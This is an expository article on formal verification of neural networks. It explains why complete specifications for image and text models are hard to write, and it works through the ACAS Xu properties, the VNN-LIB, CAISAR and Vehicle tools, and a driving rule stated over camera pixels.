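# Why the intended behaviour of image and text models is hard to specify formally, and what is specified instead

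## What a specification is and what a verifier checks

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, including untested ones. It grew out of program verification, which checks software against a specification, a precise statement of what the software should do. Someone has to write the specification first. This is easy for a sorting routine, whose output must contain the same items as its input, in sorted order. It is much less clear how to specify a network that labels photographs or separates positive film reviews from negative ones.

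In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write that formulating functional specifications for inputs such as images or text is "often impractical—if not impossible". A functional specification states which outputs are correct for which inputs, in terms of the task. They developed CAISAR, an open-source platform that translates specifications into a form that existing verification tools accept. They use the claim, without arguing for it at length, to explain why the field has concentrated on local robustness (roughly, the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the output). They also name three kinds of higher-level specification that researchers have nevertheless proposed: fairness constraints, robustness to semantic transformations (changes that people can name, such as rotating a picture), and explanations of a network's output that come with a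 formal proof.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A verifier treats a network as a function from one list of numbers to another, defined without reference to what the numbers represent. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits can take a 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale image as 784 numbers between 0 and 1 and return ten scores, one per digit. The predicted class is the digit with the highest score.

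Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, y. Between them sit three units. Each computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)  h₂ = max(x₂, 0)  h₃ = max(−x₂, 0)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

For inputs 3 and 2, the hidden values h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 1, 2 and 0, so y = 3. For inputs 4 and 9, they are 0, 9 and 0, so y = 9. The network always returns the larger of its two inputs, because h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ and h₁ adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂.

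Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual verification problem as follows:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here f is the network. P is the precondition, which picks out the inputs the requirement applies to, and Q is the postcondition, which the output for those inputs must meet. For the small network, let P be "both inputs lie between 0 and 1" and Q be "the output is at most 1". The proof has two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0, so y = x₁, which is at most 1 by P. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂, which is also at most 1 by P. Together, the two cases cover all of the infinitely many input pairs that satisfy P.

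If Q instead requires an output of at most 0.9, the property is false, because the inputs 0.95 and 0.2 give 0.75 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.95. This pair is a counterexample, meaning that it meets the precondition but its output violates the postcondition.

A verifier can also fail to reach an answer. One fast method computes a range for each unit separately. With both inputs between 0 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and h₃ is 0, so the method can only conclude that y lies between 0 and 2. It ignores the fact that a large x₂ raises h₂ and lowers h₁. A tool that stops there returns "unknown" for the original question, although the property is true. A more thorough tool would separate the two cases, as the hand proof did, but would take longer. Real networks have thousands of units that can each be on or off, and each one can double the number of cases.

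### Proof against testing, and complete against partial

Bollig gives a second network with the same layout as the first and weights that look as if they came from training. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. If the requirement is that the output lies within 0.25 of the larger input, all three tests pass. But for −5 and −5, all three middle units return zero, so the network outputs only a constant of 0.07, which is off by more than 5. Testing on samples would have found this error only if someone had thought to try negative numbers, whereas an attempt to prove the requirement for all pairs could not have succeeded.

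A counterexample is also easier for a third party to check than a claimed proof. Anyone can run the network on the counterexample once, whereas a tool's claim to have proved a property usually has to be taken on trust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring rules that reflect this difference. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150.

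"For every pair of inputs, the output equals the larger one" is a complete functional specification because it fixes the correct output for every input. "On inputs between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1" is a partial specification. Every correct network meets it, but so does a network that always returns 0. The requirement that swapping the two inputs must not change the output is also partial, since a network that adds its inputs meets it too. Partial specifications are still useful. The properties engineers wrote for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the oldest benchmark in the field, are all partial.

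Alberti and colleagues do not say whether the CAISAR claim concerns complete or partial specifications. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls proofs of functional correctness unrealistic for deep learning because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly. He means complete specifications, and he immediately adds that people can often characterise some desirable or undesirable properties of such a network. It is hard to dispute that image recognition has no complete specification. The claim that no useful partial specification can be written in terms of the task is much stronger and needs checking case by case.

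### Local robustness and the distance between two inputs

Alberti and colleagues define local robustness in one line:

for all x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′)

The input x is a single example chosen beforehand, say one image from a test set. The input x′ ranges over every input within distance ε of x. Here f returns the predicted class. The person who writes the specification chooses ε and how distance is measured.

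A common choice for images is the largest change in any single coordinate, called the ℓ∞ distance. If three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, the changes are 0.05, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. In the competition's benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ε is 1/255. For an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels, this allows each pixel to move up or down by one level.

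The choice of distance determines which altered images fall inside the set. With ε = 0.1 on a 784-pixel digit, every pixel may change by 0.1, in any mixture of lighter and darker, and the image is still inside. A speck that takes one pixel from 0 to 1 puts the image at distance 1, far outside. Bollig states robustness with a different distance, the sum of all the changes. The speck is then the smaller change, still at distance 1, while changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 78.4. Albarghouthi presents the condition "each pixel within 0.1" as a change in brightness, but it also admits every faint pattern of noise.

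With the largest-change distance, local robustness fits the form of precondition and postcondition exactly. P becomes a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and Q becomes the condition that the original class keeps the highest score. Writing P and Q doesn't require knowing what the image shows, so the same method works for digits, X-rays and road signs, which largely explains its popularity. It also means the requirement captures very little of the task, since a classifier that answers "seven" to every image satisfies it.

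### The file that a verifier reads

Most verifiers take one file containing the network, in a general exchange format called ONNX, and another containing the query, in a language called VNN-LIB. The competition has used VNN-LIB since its second edition. Version 1.0 was designed with local robustness in mind. It essentially supports limits on each input and output, and comparisons between outputs, such as "score 7 is lower than score 1".

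A query describes a counterexample, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description. For the small network above, the query would contain five conditions: x₁ is at least 0, x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is at least 0, x₂ is at most 1, and y is greater than 1. If no input meets all five, the property holds. Whoever writes the query therefore has to negate the requirement by hand, and an error there can produce a valid proof of a different property.

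This file is short for a network with two inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of a robustness query for a digit classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes, and the full query takes a couple of thousand lines to encode one line of mathematics. Version 1.0 cannot refer to an image as a whole, so every input needs its own limits. It also covers only one network, with one input list and one output list, and cannot refer to units in the middle of the network.

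People mostly get round this by moving part of the specification into the network. One competition benchmark concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its requirement compares the output with a formula over the input. The network therefore has an added connection that copies the inputs to the output side, where the query can include them. Another benchmark checks predictions for a power grid, whose physical constraints involve sines and cosines, and its network includes those constraints as extra layers. CAISAR automates this approach. It takes a property that involves several networks and some arithmetic, and builds one larger network for which a simple query is enough.

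*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the successor to version 1.0 on 14 December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the additions. A query can now declare several networks, or the same network twice, each with several inputs and outputs, and it can refer to intermediate values. For example, a user can require that a larger input never yields a smaller output by declaring two copies of the network and comparing them. The language also now has a formal definition, which version 1.0 lacked, and users must state which kind of number they mean. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, although computers round at every step, and a query must now explicitly permit this assumption.

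In version 2.0, conditions still refer to single elements, with no way to write "for every pixel", so a robustness query for a digit stays long. The arithmetic includes multiplication but not sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark still needs its extra layers. Even so, adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came with a 2.0 version, four in the second track existed only in 2.0, and the tools handled most of the new queries. The organisers plan to switch to 2.0 completely next year.

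Some properties can be stated formally but are too hard for a verifier to check in the time allowed. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to ask whether the outputs of two networks ever differ by more than 0.125 when the inputs are five numbers between 0 and 1, and every verifier they tried ran out of time.

### A missing notation or a missing definition

Complaints about specification in this field tend to confuse two problems. Sometimes people know exactly what they want, but the query language cannot express it. For example, "These two networks always give the same answer" has a simple mathematical translation, but version 1.0 of the query language could not express it unless the networks were merged first. In other cases, nobody knows how to specify the intended behaviour in any language.

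A requirement is hard to specify, rather than hard to verify, if even a mathematician with unlimited paper could not write it down. In his lecture notes, Bollig defines a logic with "for all", "there exists", linear arithmetic and direct reference to networks. It can express that a network computes a maximum, sorts a list, ignores a protected attribute, is robust, or agrees with another network. He also proves that for networks built from ReLU units, a computer can in principle decide every such statement, though the procedure is hopelessly slow for large networks. Yet he calls it extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and adds that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. To state in this logic that a network recognises dogs correctly, one would still need a condition on the pixels that holds exactly when the picture shows a dog.

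The precondition can be missing too. A specification should cover the inputs that a system could receive in use, and these are a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels, most of which look like static. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this part usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is to specify behaviour only in a small region around each training example. Neither a newer version of VNN-LIB nor CAISAR, which was built to deal with the notation problem, can supply the missing definition. Only the missing definition, not the notation problem, bears on the claim that functional specifications for images and text may be impossible.

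## Collision-avoidance networks, whose behaviour can be specified

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft (the ownship) to carry on or to turn. Researchers built a prototype of it from neural networks, and those networks became the standard example of behaviour that can be specified in terms of the task.

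### From a decision table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu first built a probabilistic model of encounters between aircraft and computed which advice best reduces the risk of collision without raising too many unnecessary alerts, producing a very large table that maps measurements to advice. Certified aircraft hardware has limited storage, so engineers proposed using neural networks to compress the table (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the table needs over 2 gigabytes and the networks less than 3 megabytes.

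The table has seven inputs. Five describe the two aircraft: the distance between them, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, the angle between their headings, and their two speeds. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advice. The engineers fixed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore takes only the five measurements, and it returns a score for each possible advice: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

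The table defined the intended behaviour before the networks existed, so for any situation it lists, an engineer can compare the network's answer with the right one. The table is nearly a complete functional specification, but it lists finitely many situations, while a network also answers for the situations in between. Exact agreement isn't quite the goal either, because a network's smoother answers sometimes perform better than the table's. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for a network because it could still give a bad answer between two tested points.

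### Ten properties and what they leave out

Katz and colleagues, including two of the engineers behind the networks, wrote down properties the networks should satisfy and checked them with Reluplex, an early verifier. Their paper defines ten properties (Cordeiro and colleagues count nine), each with exact numbers and the networks it applies to.

Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. In that situation, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed threshold:

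distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet, ownship speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second and intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second imply score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1500

The distance is about 17 kilometres. Property 3 covers the opposite kind of encounter, where the intruder is flying towards the ownship from directly ahead, meaning between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the ownship's heading. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The three exceptions are those where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least a minute.

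Both properties specify only part of the network's behaviour. Property 1 doesn't require the network to advise "clear of conflict", only to give it a low enough score. Going by the full input ranges in the original paper, the precondition of property 1 covers about 0.02% of the input space, and that of property 3 covers about one part in 40 million. These shares don't measure how often such encounters occur. A network that ignores its inputs and always gives "strong right" a score of 0, "clear of conflict" 1000 and everything else 2000 satisfies the first five properties, but an aircraft following its advice would fly in a full circle every two minutes. Property 6 rules this network out because it requires "clear of conflict" for certain distant intruders.

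Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks. It proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 and ran out of time on the other four. Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they can keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was at fault, and recognising this took knowledge of the system.

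Property 8, however, did not hold. It requires the network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". Reluplex found an input for which the network gave other advice, which also differed from the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A counterexample shows only that a network violates a requirement, but the ACAS Xu engineers could use the table and their own expertise to decide which of the two to correct.

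All ten properties concern a single answer from a single network, but avoiding a collision takes a series of answers. Each piece of advice changes the ownship's course, which changes the measurements that the next network receives. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice keeps the aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses this whole loop and shows that it is unsafe. A network can therefore provably satisfy a property such as property 3 and still be part of an unsafe system.

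### The embedding gap, worked on property 1

The networks do not work in feet. Before training, the engineers rescaled each measurement to a small number, and they rescaled the scores as well. To get back to the original scale, one multiplies a network's output by 373.95 and adds 7.5189. Anyone who wants to check property 1 on the network itself has to run this backwards for the threshold:

(1500 − 7.5189) / 373.95 ≈ 3.991

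The inputs need similar treatment. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform, requires the distance to lie between 0.6 and about 0.68 on the network's scale, the ownship's speed between 0.45 and 0.5, and the intruder's speed between −0.5 and −0.45. The distance bound of 55,947.691 feet equals 0.6 on this scale, and was probably chosen as 0.6 and then converted to feet.

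The embedding gap is the difference between a requirement stated in the terms of the problem and the numerical condition the verifier checks. Alberti and colleagues point out that the original paper gives the properties in physical units, while the files that come with Marabou, a widely used verifier, contain the rescaled numbers. A query in VNN-LIB, the usual format, does not record the conversion between the two.

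If nobody specifies this step, a verifier can correctly prove the wrong property. Suppose someone converts the inputs but forgets the output and leaves the threshold at 1500. That is equivalent to a threshold of about 561,000 on the original scale. Almost any network would pass, so the proof would be worthless even though it was valid.

Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. The tutorial for Vehicle, another specification language, lists ownship speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, but the range in the original paper starts at 100. Someone who normalised speeds using the midpoint and width of the tutorial's range would convert 1,145 to (1,145 − 600) / 1,200, or about 0.454, instead of 0.45. The proof would then leave out aircraft flying between 1,145 and about 1,150 feet per second, and the verifier's output would not show the omission.

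Rescaling can be reversed, but treating a discrete input as continuous adds values that the input can never take. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", coded as 0 and 1. Verifiers slow down sharply when they have to handle separate cases, so people usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to nothing in the problem.

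### One specification, four verifiers

CAISAR's language extends WhyML, a language for specifying and verifying ordinary programs. For property 1, Alberti and colleagues define the rescaling as two short functions and state the requirement in the original units, with the threshold at 1500. CAISAR then adds the rescaling to the network, so that it takes distances in feet and returns scores on the original scale. An aviation expert can check the numbers in such a specification without knowing how the network was trained.

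They ran all ten properties through four tools, first on the network's own scale and then in the original units. On the network's scale, nnenum proved eight properties and found counterexamples to the other two, 7 and 8. Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large and covers the full range of all five measurements. Reluplex had run out of time on it, but nnenum decided it in two minutes. PyRAT proved six properties and ran out of time on four.

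Verification was harder in the original units. PyRAT now proved only properties 1 and 2 and ran out of time on the rest, including property 10, which it had previously proved in 13 seconds. nnenum gave the same answers as before except on three properties, where it crashed because of a known bug in how it reads network files. Marabou could not run any of these queries because it lacks an operation that CAISAR's conversion needs. Much of the slowdown occurs because CAISAR's conversion handles each input separately, while verifiers are fastest on whole arrays.

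More worryingly, maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou, reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 in the original units, although Marabou and nnenum had both proved these properties on the network's scale. It also reported a counterexample to property 10 on the network's scale, although Marabou had proved the property on that scale too. Alberti and colleagues treat these counterexamples as errors. For property 10, they suspect rounding, because maraboupy issued warnings about its arithmetic and CAISAR writes numbers at a higher precision than the networks use. They reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers.

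A user running only maraboupy would have concluded that property 10 was false. Running several verifiers from one specification exposed the conflict, which is a good argument for a platform like CAISAR. But the experiment also shows that stating a requirement in readable units has a drawback, even for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units.

### Vehicle, and a car in a crosswind

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a language of the same name in which people state a requirement once, in readable form, and a compiler produces the queries for the verifier. The user also writes down the rescaling. CAISAR adds this rescaling to the network, whereas Vehicle leaves the network unchanged and uses algebra to rewrite the requirement, replacing every physical quantity with the network's own inputs and outputs.

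Their example is a simulated car on a straight road 6 units wide, with a crosswind pushing it sideways. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change in sideways speed. The wind can shift by at most 1 per time step, and a reading can be off by at most 0.25. The car must never leave the road.

They proved this in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, on the assumption that the network obeys one rule. If x is the current reading and y the previous one, and both lie within 3.25 of the centre, then

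−1.25 < network(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25

The term 2x − y is where the car would be at the next step if it kept moving as it just had, so the rule limits where the car ends up after the network's correction. Sensor errors can add 0.75 to this (twice 0.25 for x and once for y), and a shift in the wind can add 1. The total stays below 3, half the width of the road.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, a later paper on the language, train the network on readings rescaled from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1. The compiler turns the limits of ±3.25 into 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the rule into two queries that ask for violations. One of them contains the condition

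16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

where x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings and y₀ is the network's output. A reader could hardly guess that this is about a car drifting off a road. In the compiler's case, though, there is a formal proof that the translation into queries preserves the meaning of the requirement.

Unlike the ten ACAS Xu properties, the rule for the network in the car example follows from what the whole system needs, so proving the rule completes the proof that the car stays on the road. The scenario is a toy, as its designers admit, and its model of the wind and the sensor is an assumption. Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can, which mostly limits it to linear conditions.

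Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap. This is accurate for CAISAR's tutorial, in which the user types in the rescaled values 0.6 and 3.991 by hand. It is less accurate for the version that Alberti and colleagues describe, which handles the rescaling but, unlike Vehicle, does not connect the result to a proof about a larger system.

### What made specification possible

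The two languages helped only because the engineers knew what they wanted. CAISAR's tutorial attributes the popularity of ACAS Xu as a benchmark to its "low dimensionality and well-defined semantics". Each network has five inputs, all physical quantities, so a precondition such as "the intruder is far away" is a comparison between one input and one number. Experts could also say which advice belongs in which region of the input space. They had a table to consult, and when property 2 failed, they could tell that the requirement was too strict.

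Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is not easy to apply to language and computer vision, because those fields lack clearly defined criteria for a correct answer. The ACAS Xu network was also easier to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which other equipment on the aircraft has already converted from raw sensor signals. None of the ten properties covers errors in that conversion. If the network had to find the intruder in a camera image instead, distance would no longer be one of its inputs, and nobody could write property 1 as a few comparisons.

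## A vehicle in the same lane, a requirement that cannot be written over pixels

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example a requirement any motorist would understand: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. The network drives a car using images from a windscreen camera. Each image is 900 pixels wide and 256 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 691,200 numbers in total. The network returns a steering angle and an acceleration, so the postcondition is a single inequality, acceleration ≤ 0, and the difficulty lies entirely in the precondition.

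The rule comes from section 46.2-816 of the Virginia driving code, which forbids drivers to follow another vehicle too closely. Virginia measures closeness as a gap of two, three or four seconds. Mozumder and colleagues chose a distance that they take to be shorter than any gap the law allows, and their rule only forbids accelerating within that distance, where the law might require braking. The rule is therefore a partial specification. A network that breaks it should also be breaking the law, but one that obeys it may still drive illegally.

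Even when stated in words, the rule isn't quite right. At 18 kilometres per hour, a two-second gap is 10 metres, and at lower speeds it is shorter. A car moving off in a queue can therefore accelerate 8 metres behind the next car while keeping a two-second gap, but the rule forbids this. An engineer could add a minimum speed to the precondition, but a single picture doesn't show the car's speed.

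### Writing the precondition over pixels

Geometry can translate much of the requirement into conditions on positions in the image. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and looks straight ahead, with a 90-degree field of view across its 900 pixels. A point on the road 10 metres away then appears about 68 rows below the horizon, and nearer points appear lower. "Within 10 metres" becomes the condition that the vehicle's rear tyres meet the road at least 68 rows below the horizon. "In the same lane" becomes the condition that the vehicle's columns at that row lie between those of the left and right lane markings.

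These comparisons are as simple as those in the ACAS Xu properties. But the row of the tyres and the columns of the markings are not among the 691,200 inputs, so someone has to define them in terms of pixels.

Dark pixels in the right rows could be tyres, but they could also be shadows, wet patches or fresh asphalt. Width in pixels is ambiguous too, because it depends on distance. With the same camera, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 81 pixels at 10 metres but only 36 at 22.5 metres, the same as a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide at 10 metres. A formula based on width would need some way to distinguish the two. Lane markings are no easier to specify. Mozumder and colleagues point out that they can be solid, dashed or double, that paint ages, that lanes curve, and that lighting and the road surface change how all of this looks. Every exception needs another clause in the formula, and nobody knows when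 the list would be complete.

The other way is to start from an example, such as a photograph of a car 8 metres ahead in the same lane, and let every colour value change by up to one brightness level. This precondition is a box, which verifiers handle well, and the postcondition is still acceleration ≤ 0. But it covers only a tiny part of the driving rule. If the car ahead moves sideways by a single pixel, the values along its edges change by far more than one level, so the new picture falls outside the box. Mozumder and colleagues worked with 10,885 pictures from a driving simulator. Boxes around all of those that show a vehicle close ahead would still miss practically every picture a camera takes on a real road.

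### Where the argument comes from

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first version July 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They call writing such specifications hard, "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Two years after the first version, Seshia, Desai and colleagues made the same claim about any network that mimics human perception, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. Neither paper argues the point at length. Both soon advise engineers to specify the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from obstacles.

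*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposes including a driving simulator in the verification problem. Its example is the requirement that a car detect and avoid all pedestrians. The paper argues that this requirement cannot be written over pixels because no exact description exists of what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can describe which arrays of pixels are sensible pictures. It adds that anyone who could read the number and position of pedestrians from the pixels without error would already have solved the problem.

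Albarghouthi used this to argue that people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot define them. Cordeiro and colleagues repeated the point about sensible pictures, and Alberti and colleagues condensed the argument into half a sentence about high-dimensional inputs. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Julien Girard-Satabin co-wrote *CAMUS* and both papers from 2025. None of these works contains a proof that the specification cannot exist, so the argument depends on its premises, which differ a good deal in strength.

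### The premise that no single pixel means anything

One input to ACAS Xu is the distance to the intruder, whereas the 300,000th number in a camera picture is the brightness of one colour at one spot, from which nobody can conclude anything about vehicles. A network is not hard to specify because its individual inputs are uninformative in this way.

Consider a network that takes the same 691,200 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and must return their mean. Its specification fits on one line:

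for all x, |f(x) − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n| ≤ 0.01, with n = 691,200

This is a complete functional specification, up to the tolerance of 0.01. No single pixel means anything here either, and the requirement makes sense for every array, including pure static. One can prove by hand that a very simple network meets it. If the network computes one weighted sum, and each weight differs from 1/n by at most 0.00000001, the error is at most 691,200 times that, or about 0.007. One could not write the requirement directly in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, but this is only a gap in the notation.

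A task can be hard to specify even when the network has few inputs. Suppose a network takes temperature and humidity and decides whether the weather is pleasant. Nobody can write down a correct answer for every pair of values. High dimension makes query files long and verification slow, but the specification is hard to write because nobody has defined the task's concepts in terms of the inputs.

Alberti and colleagues mention only high dimension, so their explanation is incomplete at best. Girard-Satabin and colleagues, like CAISAR's tutorial, say ACAS Xu is easy to specify because its inputs have a defined meaning as well as because there are few of them. Their own test case shows that the meaning matters more. It uses black-and-white pictures in which every white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must advise a change of direction whenever an obstacle lies in the bottom half. For a picture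 of 900 by 256 pixels, the precondition would be that every pixel is 0 or 1 and that at least one of the 115,200 pixels in the bottom half is 1. This precondition is long but completely clear, because the researchers defined an obstacle as a white pixel. Seshia and colleagues similarly observe in their 2018 survey that the complete specifications for ordinary sorting programs also apply to networks that learn to sort lists, whatever the length of the list.

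### The premise that one fact has countless appearances

A red van at dusk and a white lorry at noon have few pixel values in common, yet both can satisfy the precondition of the driving rule. Mozumder and colleagues stress this variety most, but variety alone does not prevent a formal specification. A short formula picks out every picture with a mean brightness above 0.5, even though a vast number of those pictures have nothing else in common. Nobody knows such a formula for vehicles, so this premise again depends on the missing definition.

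Dimension does matter here, because it rules out the obvious substitute for a formula, a list of the right output for every input. The designers of ACAS Xu could compute a table of the right advice because five measurements, the time and the previous advice gave a manageable number of combinations. But there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels.

### The premise that nobody can define a realistic picture

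Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but that few make sense and "one cannot describe which ones". If a precondition admits the senseless arrays, a verifier may report a violation on one that no camera could produce. A precondition that is too narrow excludes images the car will encounter, so the proof does not cover them.

The missing definition of a realistic image is a bigger problem for some requirements than for others. A correct formula for "a vehicle is within 10 metres" would already exclude static, because static shows no vehicle. The problem is worse for requirements that don't mention what the picture shows, such as the requirement that any two similar inputs receive the same answer. Other requirements make sense for every array of pixels. For example, an engineer can require that the acceleration never exceed 3 metres per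 second squared, whatever the camera delivers. This limit is useful, but a line of ordinary code that caps the output would guarantee it just as well.

This premise involves both the number of inputs and their meaning. Which pictures are realistic depends on the world and the camera, so it can't be determined from the mathematics of arrays alone. The question hardly comes up when there are few inputs. Most combinations of ACAS Xu's five measurements, for example, describe an encounter that could happen.

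### The premise that a correct formula would already be the recogniser

Suppose someone wrote a formula V(x) that is true exactly when the picture x shows a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane. The car's software could then compute V for every picture and stop accelerating whenever it is true, so nobody would need to train or verify a network for this purpose. This circularity objection is the best-known part of the argument, and it concerns only what the formula means.

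People train networks on tasks for which they have no formula, which explains why there is no formula for "vehicle". A formula could still be useful alongside a network. The ACAS Xu engineers already had a table of the right advice, but they still wanted networks because these were smaller. Similarly, a formula for "vehicle" might take an hour per picture to compute, which would be too slow for use in traffic but acceptable for a specification.

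A definition can also specify a result without saying how to compute it. For example, "the same items, in order" defines the result of sorting but doesn't explain how to sort. Similarly, we could define V(x) to be true if the camera would record x from some scene with a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane. This is precise, given mathematical descriptions of scenes and of the camera, but it is impractical as a recogniser because computing it would mean searching through all possible scenes. The definition avoids the circularity by assuming a model of how scenes turn into pictures. Specifications that use simulators are based on this idea.

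Finally, the circularity objection concerns a formula that is right about every picture. A partial specification can use a formula that misses most vehicles, as long as it is never wrong when it reports one. The box around a photograph of a car 8 metres ahead is such a formula, though it is clearly not a recogniser. There may be formulas between this box and a full recogniser that cover many more pictures. The objection gives no reason to doubt this, and suggests only that formulas are harder to write the more pictures they cover.

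### The premise that people set the standard

When a network labels pictures of cats or translates into Hindi, the only test of whether its answer is correct is whether competent people would accept it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had this in mind when they mentioned the Turing test. People disagree, and their concepts have unclear boundaries, so someone would consider any exact formula wrong.

The driving rule depends on human judgement less than these tasks do. Whether an object is 10 metres away is a physical fact, which a laser can measure without anyone looking at a picture. The rule's other words are vaguer, since a horse-drawn cart may or may not count as a vehicle, and a car with two wheels across the line may or may not be in the same lane. Engineers can simply decide such cases, for instance by counting a car as in the lane if one wheel is inside the markings. They can also write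 the requirement for clear cases only, as Mozumder and colleagues did when they replaced "too closely" with a distance that they considered too close by any standard. Vague words therefore prevent a complete specification that everyone would accept, but they cause few problems for a partial one.

### A Lego road and 385 photographs

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) describe trying to go through the whole process with a real camera. They built a track from Lego road plates, took 385 photographs with a small robot car at various positions on it, and recorded the coordinates of the centre of the path for each photograph. Their network takes a grey-scale picture of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 numbers, and returns the two coordinates.

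Ideally, one would prove that the network always finds the centre of the path. That proof would need a precondition describing pictures of Lego roads and a postcondition referring to the path's true position, but no known formula defines either in terms of pixels. The researchers instead specified local robustness: if no pixel of a given photograph changes by more than ε, neither output coordinate may move by more than δ. They explain that input regions are difficult to specify for all but the simplest low-dimensional problems, and name ACAS Xu as the exception. They note that there are therefore no real guarantees for unseen data.

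They trained the network twice, once normally and once with a penalty for breaking the robustness requirement. The penalty made violations much rarer during training, but this does not prove that the network meets the requirement, and no verifier produced a proof. One leading tool did not suit networks that return coordinates instead of classes. Of the four verifiers they managed to install through a common interface, two rejected the network because they did not support some of its operations, one stopped with an error, and one returned "unknown".

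A sixth tool, NNV, computed limits on the network's output for small changes to one photograph. When each pixel could change by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level if the values run from 0 to 1, NNV placed the centre of the path between columns 9 and 107 of 112. At 0.01, it could rule out almost nothing. The results were nearly the same for both versions of the network. A tool that overestimates the possible outputs can return wide limits even for a stable network, so these limits don't establish that the network is sensitive to small changes, although Bukhari and colleagues take them as a sign that it is.

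Their experience supports the claim that researchers fall back on local robustness because they cannot specify more. It also shows that attempts to prove local robustness can fail. Those failures are a problem of verification, however, and would have occurred even with a perfect specification.

### Requirements on the answers alone

Albarghouthi gives examples of properties that people can state for a task they cannot define. One is that a network reporting how the objects in a picture are arranged should never report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. This requirement is about the task and fits in one line. Because it constrains only the network's answers, it needs no definition of an object and applies to every array of pixels, without a precondition.

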